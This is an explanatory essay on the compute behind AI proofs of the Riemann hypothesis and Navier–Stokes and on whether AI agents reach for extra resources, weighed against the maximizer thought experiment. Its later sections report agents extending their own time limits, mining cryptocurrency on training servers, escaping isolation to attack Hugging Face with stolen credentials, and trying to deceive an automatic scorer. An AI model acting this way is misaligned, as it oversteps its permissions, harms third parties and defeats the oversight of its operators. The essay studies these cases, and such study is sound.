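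A week before Alpöge's release, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, pointed to another Lean project on the Riemann hypothesis. It verified that the zeros up to a height of 100 million, about 248 million of them, lie on the line. The project took 66 million lines of code, excluding blank lines and documentation, and more than 240,000 processor-hours on a supercomputer. Alpöge's proof covers infinitely many zeros in about a quarter as many lines. The times differ by a factor of roughly 70,000, though they aren't strictly comparable because building a library is more work than checking an export.

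### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

OpenAI has published much more about the resources used to produce its own best-known proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they can, if a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

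OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. On 1 September, researchers there heard rumors that two of the institute's problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on every open one, along with a few other problems. They sorted the agents into groups whose members could exchange messages. They assigned some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others to prove that flows can break down.

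Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They found a breakdown there, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed those agents the Euler solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect useful insights from each group and pass them on.

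The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached its answer on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, out of about 300 billion for all the problems. Spread evenly over the 88 hours, the 130 billion tokens come to 410,000 a second, or 41 a second for each of 10,000 agents.

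OpenAI executives told reporters on a call that the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. The true cost of the internal model is unknown, but this estimate fits what the executives said. Epoch AI, a research group, cites reports that OpenAI spent $4.8 billion in 2024 on computing to train and run its models. At that rate, $6.5 million would have paid for about half a day.

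### From tokens to electricity

OpenAI's account gives no figure for energy, so a conversion needs an assumption. Suppose each output token takes 5 joules, including cooling and the model's reading of its instructions and of other agents' messages. Then

130 billion tokens × 5 joules = 6.5 × 10¹¹ joules, or about 180 megawatt-hours

An average American home uses about 10.5 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, so 180 megawatt-hours would supply 17 homes for a year. The same assumptions allow a comparison with smaller jobs, such as Claude's Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that this took a team of agents just under two weeks and about six billion output tokens. The dollar figures all use Willison's price, but Anthropic's costs may differ.

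| Job | Output tokens | Cost at $50 per million | Electricity at 5 joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, August | 31 million | $1,550 | 0.04 MWh |
| Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem | 6 billion | $300,000 | 8 MWh |
| Navier–Stokes | 130 billion | $6.5 million | 180 MWh |
| All the problems in OpenAI's September run | 300 billion | $15 million | 420 MWh |

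Five joules could easily be too low for a very large model whose agents read long documents. The $6.5 million gives a second estimate. If an AI chip costs $3 an hour and draws a kilowatt with its cooling, that money pays for about 2.2 million chip-hours and 2,200 megawatt-hours, enough for about 200 homes for a year. This is twelve times the first estimate, which shows how uncertain any estimate from outside OpenAI is. Even if all $6.5 million had gone on electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would have bought only about 81,000 megawatt-hours.

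All of these figures are far below a planet's resources. The 2,200 megawatt-hours equal the solar energy that reaches Earth in about 46 millionths of a second. The 50 million AI chips assumed earlier for the whole world could have completed the run in under three minutes. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the run used at most about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The agent in the earlier example thought that a proof might need between 10²⁵ and 10⁷⁵ operations, so even its lowest estimate would have been too high for this theorem.

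These sums leave out the model's training, which the proof depended on. OpenAI trained the model for many purposes, so only part of that training counts toward the Navier–Stokes proof, and there is no rule for deciding how much.

### Bounds on the Riemann proof

On the day of the release, Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complained that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. The post argued that compute was central to the proof and limits what an individual can achieve with AI. No figure had become public by early December.

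At about 15 tokens a line, writing 17 million lines of Lean once takes roughly 255 million tokens, or fewer if scripts generated part of the code. That is eight times the output of the August attempt, before counting any failed ideas or corrections. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a better guide to what it takes to write a long proof in Lean, but there Claude didn't have to discover the argument, because Andrew Wiles had published it in the 1990s.

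As a high estimate, if Alpöge had spent all 41 days running agents at the rate of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, he would have used about 1.5 trillion tokens and, on the larger of the two energy estimates, 24,000 megawatt-hours. That is the energy in the sunlight that reaches Earth in half a millisecond. Every AI chip in the world running for 41 days would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which is the upper limit on what he could have used. A year of the sunlight reaching Earth would power 30 million times as many operations on the same kind of chip.

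The proof also consumed more than it required. A group at Anthropic shortened the Lean code by more than 99 percent. Alessandro Masullo worked for over a decade without AI on a different proof, which runs to 940 pages. Mowshowitz reports that the manuscript is far from ready, by Masullo's own account, and has many problems. If someone repairs it, the energy comparison will be striking, because a human brain running at 20 watts for ten years uses less than 2 megawatt-hours.

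### Who decided what to spend

In OpenAI's run, people chose the problems, started the agents and moved them from one problem to another. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the company's mathematicians as directing the 10,000 agents. More compute helped, as premise 2 requires, but the demand was finite, and both projects reached a proof using a company's existing computers. The difficulty of a famous theorem is therefore not enough by itself to expect that an AI would need a planet's resources to prove it.

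The agent in the thought experiment differs from these systems in its goal. Claude and OpenAI's model are language models that developers trained for many kinds of work, and nobody has shown that either one valued a proof for its own sake. A maximizer given the same hardware might have found the same proof and then seized more machines to remove its last doubts. OpenAI also says it monitored and isolated its agents throughout the September run, so they had no easy way to acquire more machines.

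People also learned only afterwards how little compute the proof had used. The forecast on the site Metaculus for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s in July and still around 2035 a week before the announcement. Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. Forecasts of when a proof would come depend on more than compute, but people who could foresee how little compute it needed would hardly have missed the date by so much.

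The August attempt would have been a poor guide as well. If the successful proof took as many tokens as the Navier–Stokes proof, the failed attempt used only 0.02 percent of the tokens needed. An agent deciding in September how much hardware to acquire could have concluded from that failure that it needed a little more, or a million times more.

After these proofs, the companies went on to other problems. Williams writes that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, while Kakaes counts 377. Alpöge expects his method to extend to a still more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. On the day he announced his proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes. Within a week, the odds on prediction markets that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. (P versus NP asks whether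 every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.) Mowshowitz considers the rise an overreaction.

One success also made the next attempt more attractive. The Euler solution increased p₁ − p₀ for Navier–Stokes in the formula for the value of extra compute, and OpenAI responded by assigning more agents to that problem. OpenAI's October result then gave Alpöge a starting point for his own proof. This is the pattern of a task that creates more tasks, except that the people running the companies had the open-ended objective, rather than their models.

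Rivalry added to the demand for compute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company began its run after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. OpenAI wanted to find out how capable its new model was, and it spent more than the $1 million prize, which it said it did not intend to claim.

### The canary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 2001 book gave the thought experiment its present name, responded to the proof with alarm. He called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Because the target had been chosen decades earlier, nobody could object, as they could with other famous problems, that AI had solved one that happened to be easy for it. He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Such uranium is not weapons-grade,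 but most of the work of making it so is already done.

Yudkowsky's argument about selection is good, but the older texts support it less than his wording suggests. His own book and Bostrom's use the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a harmless goal, and another hard calculation would have served as well. Neither book treats the proof itself as the warning sign. Yudkowsky's fear in 2026 is about capability, because he expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

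Williams recalls Bostrom's version of the scenario and allows that the proof may mean superintelligence is terrifyingly close. But he suggests that the kind of intelligence that proves theorems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a model could solve the hardest problems there but struggle to plan a wedding. He adds that nobody knows whether the breakthrough foreshadows faster progress in AI.

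The two readings differ less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky's claim covers only work that can be tested, and nothing can check a wedding the way Lean checks a proof. They disagree about AI research. A change that trains a model to the same accuracy with half the compute is easy to measure, which favors Yudkowsky's reading. It is much harder to measure whether a new idea will still work at a larger scale, or whether the resulting model is safe to use. The thought experiment also requires more practical abilities, and a proof in number theory is very little evidence that an AI could run mines and chip factories or overcome the people in its way.

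## Whether today's AI agents reach for more resources

An AI system takes the first step toward the catastrophe when it seeks more compute, time or access than its operators gave it for an ordinary task. Several systems have done this since 2024. How far each case supports the thought experiment depends on what the system took, how often, and whether it helped with the task.

### More time for a slow experiment

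In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented The AI Scientist, a system that used language models to design machine-learning experiments, run them and write papers about the results. Sakana set a time limit for each experiment. When an experiment ran over, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Sakana did not report how often this happened.

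The extra time would have helped with the task, and changing one number is easier than rewriting slow code, so the case fits the argument on a tiny scale. But Sakana had done little to separate the system from the code that controlled it, and a programmer who saw a time-out error might have made the same edit without wanting more resources.

The same system used more hardware in two other incidents, but these are weaker evidence. In one, the system wrote code that kept launching new copies of itself until someone intervened. In the other, it saved a copy of a model after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. Neither helped the experiment, and both look like ordinary programming mistakes.

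### Processors diverted to mining

A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported a stranger case in *Let It Flow* (2025). The team was using reinforcement learning to train an agent on tasks such as programming, and the agent could run code on the team's servers. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from those servers. The team first suspected a break-in or a configuration error, but then found from its training logs that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

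The agent had mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training, among other unauthorized actions. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and its tasks did not require it. The violations recurred irregularly across several training runs, but the paper gives no count.

*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of the training. "Side effects" seems right, but the evidence for "instrumental" is weak. Mining cryptocurrency took processors away from training, whereas the Riemann system would turn everything else into processors. Mining would have helped the agent only if it had meant to spend the proceeds on something useful, and the team describes no such plan. The programming tasks came with tests of the agent's code, and mined coins would not have helped it pass them.

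Imitation may explain the choice of mining better. Language models learn from text that includes many accounts of intruders installing mining software on hacked servers. An agent that had started to act like an intruder might have continued with what intruders usually do next. This is only a guess, but a plan to complete the programming task would not explain the mining. The incident is better evidence for premise 4, that a system can get more compute, because the agent put real hardware to its own use and the developers found out from a firewall.

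### What OpenAI's agents wanted

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main evidence was the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked.

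Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs, because the flaw isn't serious enough. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to pass anyway. Within hours the group had worked out what data to submit, but the agents believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They spent the next few days trying to learn about the scorer and deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed on the first day.

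The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
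| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two most common motives relate directly to passing the test. The next two are closer to instrumental convergence, because credentials and general knowledge of a system are useful for many goals. Ajeya Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents did many things for "broad, opportunistic, instrumental convergence-type reasons". For example, they worked hard to improve their internet access, which they regarded as a general capability that might help the group. In her essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that agents often tried to make the group more capable even when this didn't particularly help with their own tasks.

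The agents took over a cloud machine that someone else was renting, but they valued it mostly as a convenient route to the internet, not for its extra computing power. More processors would not have helped them exploit a flaw that was otherwise unusable. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can gather general-purpose means to an end, but weaker evidence about whether they would gather hardware for a task that needs it.

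The agents' situation fits one part of the argument about compute, that a system with poor prospects has reason to take bigger risks. An agent with an impossible task has almost no chance of passing honestly, so nearly any gamble improves its prospects. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the overwhelming majority of the agents active in the group had impossible tasks. Their poor prospects could explain this, but agents with solvable tasks may also have finished before they could discover the group.

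Some agents weighed such gambles explicitly. One agreed to an experiment that would end its run, reasoning that its chances were probably close to zero already. Another backed out of an experiment because it saw more than a 10 percent risk of ruining its run and was over 90 percent confident in the evidence for its answer. The formula for the value of extra resources leads to the same choices.

A limit on each agent can also fail to limit the total work. Each of these agents had a fixed budget, but the one that had set up the group's main channel passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer then assigned work to many others, so the project could outlast the agent that began it without any agent exceeding its budget.

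The figures for motives are approximate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. They had no time to check the motive labels in detail. The model doing the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

### Asking models what they would do

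Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same situations. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test, InstrumentalEval. Its 76 written scenarios fall into six categories, including avoiding shutdown, gaining extra access to a system and making copies of oneself. A second model judges whether each answer proposes or endorses such behavior. The researchers suspected that training a model directly to achieve goals would make such answers more common than training it on human feedback would. In one of their early examples, a model given the goal of making money pursued self-replication.

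In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) used the same scenarios to test how much a short instruction changes the result. One instruction told the model to put uninterrupted completion of its task first and keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden, and forbade actions such as copying itself or resisting shutdown. The table shows how often the judge found instrumental behavior in the answers of six Qwen3 models. "Base" models have not been trained to follow instructions, and "Thinking" models reason at length before answering.

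| Model | Told to protect its ability to finish | Told to accept human control |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, Base | 66% | 24% |
| 4 billion parameters, Instruct | 72% | 4% |
| 4 billion parameters, Thinking | 82% | 10% |
| 30 billion parameters, Base | 60% | 25% |
| 30 billion parameters, Instruct | 82% | 3% |
| 30 billion parameters, Thinking | 73% | 4% |

The effect of the instruction is far too large to be due to chance. For the larger Instruct model, the exact percentages are consistent with a fall from 58 of 71 answers to 2. The two Instruct models differ by only one answer in the last column, which is too little to show that larger models are safer. Hoscilowicz also warns against reading much into differences of a few percentage points.

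The first instruction practically told the models to seek resources, so the high numbers do not show that the models are inclined to do so. Every run included at least one of the two instructions, so the experiment did not test what the models do by default. The models also only wrote answers and had no chance to acquire a real computer.

The result is still encouraging for an agent with a compute-hungry goal, since a few words suppressed nearly all the worrying answers. But an operator who writes "keep going until you have a proof, whatever it takes" may be giving the first instruction without realizing it. An instruction that works for a single written answer may also stop working after an agent has failed many times. OpenAI's agents were clearly told to use only the specified flaw, and they spent days trying to get around that instruction.

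### Losing count of enough

Language models can also pursue too much of something without any plan to benefit from it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models in simple text-based games, with ten runs of 100 steps for each game. In one game, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature, and in another it had two such targets. In the other games, it had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it or balance several goods with diminishing returns.

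The last of these games gives a higher score for balancing two goods than for pursuing only one. Suppose the value of each good is the square root of its quantity. Fifty units of each are then worth about 14 in total, but 100 units of one and none of the other are worth only 10. A model that maximizes only its score should therefore divide its effort between the two goods.

The models mostly held a single target, but with two they often began well and then drifted into increasing one quantity without limit, even though the feedback made both objectives clear. An explicit hint improved their play in the balancing game. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that these failures are more than confusion, because they consistently resemble a runaway maximizer's behavior.

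The outcome resembles a maximizer's, but the cause may be quite different. A real maximizer would have kept to the targets, because overshooting them lowered its score. One explanation the paper considers is that the models imitated their own earlier moves. After ten moves that each raise a quantity, the text looks like a list of increases, so the most likely continuation is another increase.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. The study gave agents a goal and then pressured them to pursue competing ones. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Every model drifted to some extent, and drift was greater in models that became more prone to repeating patterns as the text grew longer. The models in both studies are now well out of date, so the rates may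 have changed a lot.

This kind of failure makes a capped objective less reassuring. A system that has to keep a cluster at 1,000 processors might go on ordering more because its log already contains a long series of orders. It could do this without believing that the extra processors were useful, so the argument about the value of compute would not apply. But a system that is only repeating itself has no strategy for getting around obstacles, so an ordinary spending limit would probably stop it.

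### Habit, length or planning

Training could have given OpenAI's agents a habit of doing anything to finish a task. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra says OpenAI's own report indicates that earlier training had rewarded some attacks on infrastructure and attempts to escape isolation. Smaller experiments show how such habits form. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit for reward without being told to.

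Habit explains well why agents so readily joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often took up a role without thinking much about whether it would help their own task, whereas a careful planner would consider that first.

But Cotra points out that training could not have rewarded the whole campaign, because the agents had never attacked Hugging Face before. They had to combine familiar moves into something new. She compares them to people, who have instincts from evolution and also a general ability to plan, which they can use to pursue ambitions that evolution never selected for.

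Reward for longer reasoning is a less likely cause of the attack, though it affects how much compute models use. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model R1-Zero wrote longer and longer answers during reinforcement learning, without being told to. More thinking often produced better answers. But Liu and colleagues showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that the scoring method also favored longer wrong answers. It divided the penalty for a wrong answer by the number of tokens, so each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer received a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a 1,000-token one. This can make a model use more of the compute it is given, but doesn't explain why it would look for resources elsewhere.

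Varying the task would be a good way to separate habit from planning. An agent acting from habit should seek extra access even when its task is easy, while an agent that plans should do so mainly when the access improves its chances. Cotra says that investigators would need to rerun the July test with different impossible tasks to identify the cause, but OpenAI has shut down the main model involved. The best available hint comes from a biology task for which OpenAI had failed to provide a working tool. The agent escaped its restrictions and cheated there too, so the cause seems more likely to be that the tasks were impossible than that they involved hacking, though one more case can't settle the question.

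The most plausible account of what happened in July combines the two explanations, with the agents learning in training not to give up and using their general planning ability to find methods. For the thought experiment, this combination matters more than whether the agents "really" wanted resources. An agent acting only from habit would probably seek only things it had met in training, such as files, passwords and servers, but one that can also plan might seek resources that no training task had included.

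### Agents that settle for less

Other evidence, some of it directly about compute, points the opposite way. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing difficulty. The models used more tokens as the puzzles got harder, but only up to a point. Beyond that they used fewer, even though they had plenty of their allowance left, whereas a compute-hungry agent should keep using more.

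In 2025 the software company Cognition reported similar behavior in practical work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush through tasks when it believed it was running out of space in its context window, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. It often believed this long before it was true. Cognition got better results by giving the model a much larger window than it would let the model use. When the model thought space was short, it did less work and did not try to get more space.

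A few agents in the July incident also held back. One refused to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious. Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretenses. Wijk and colleagues found that such scruples rarely changed what agents did, and none of the agents they studied tried to alert a human.

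Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August is closer to the thought experiment than any of these cases. Like OpenAI's agents in July, Claude had a task it could not complete with the means it had, and it could not know how much more compute would be enough. Claude ended with a partial result and offered to write a paper. One possible reason for the difference is that a better bound on the zeros was worth having even without a proof, whereas an agent in the July test gained nothing by correctly reporting that its task was impossible. Developers could test how much this matters by giving credit for such reports and counting how many agents still look for another way to pass.
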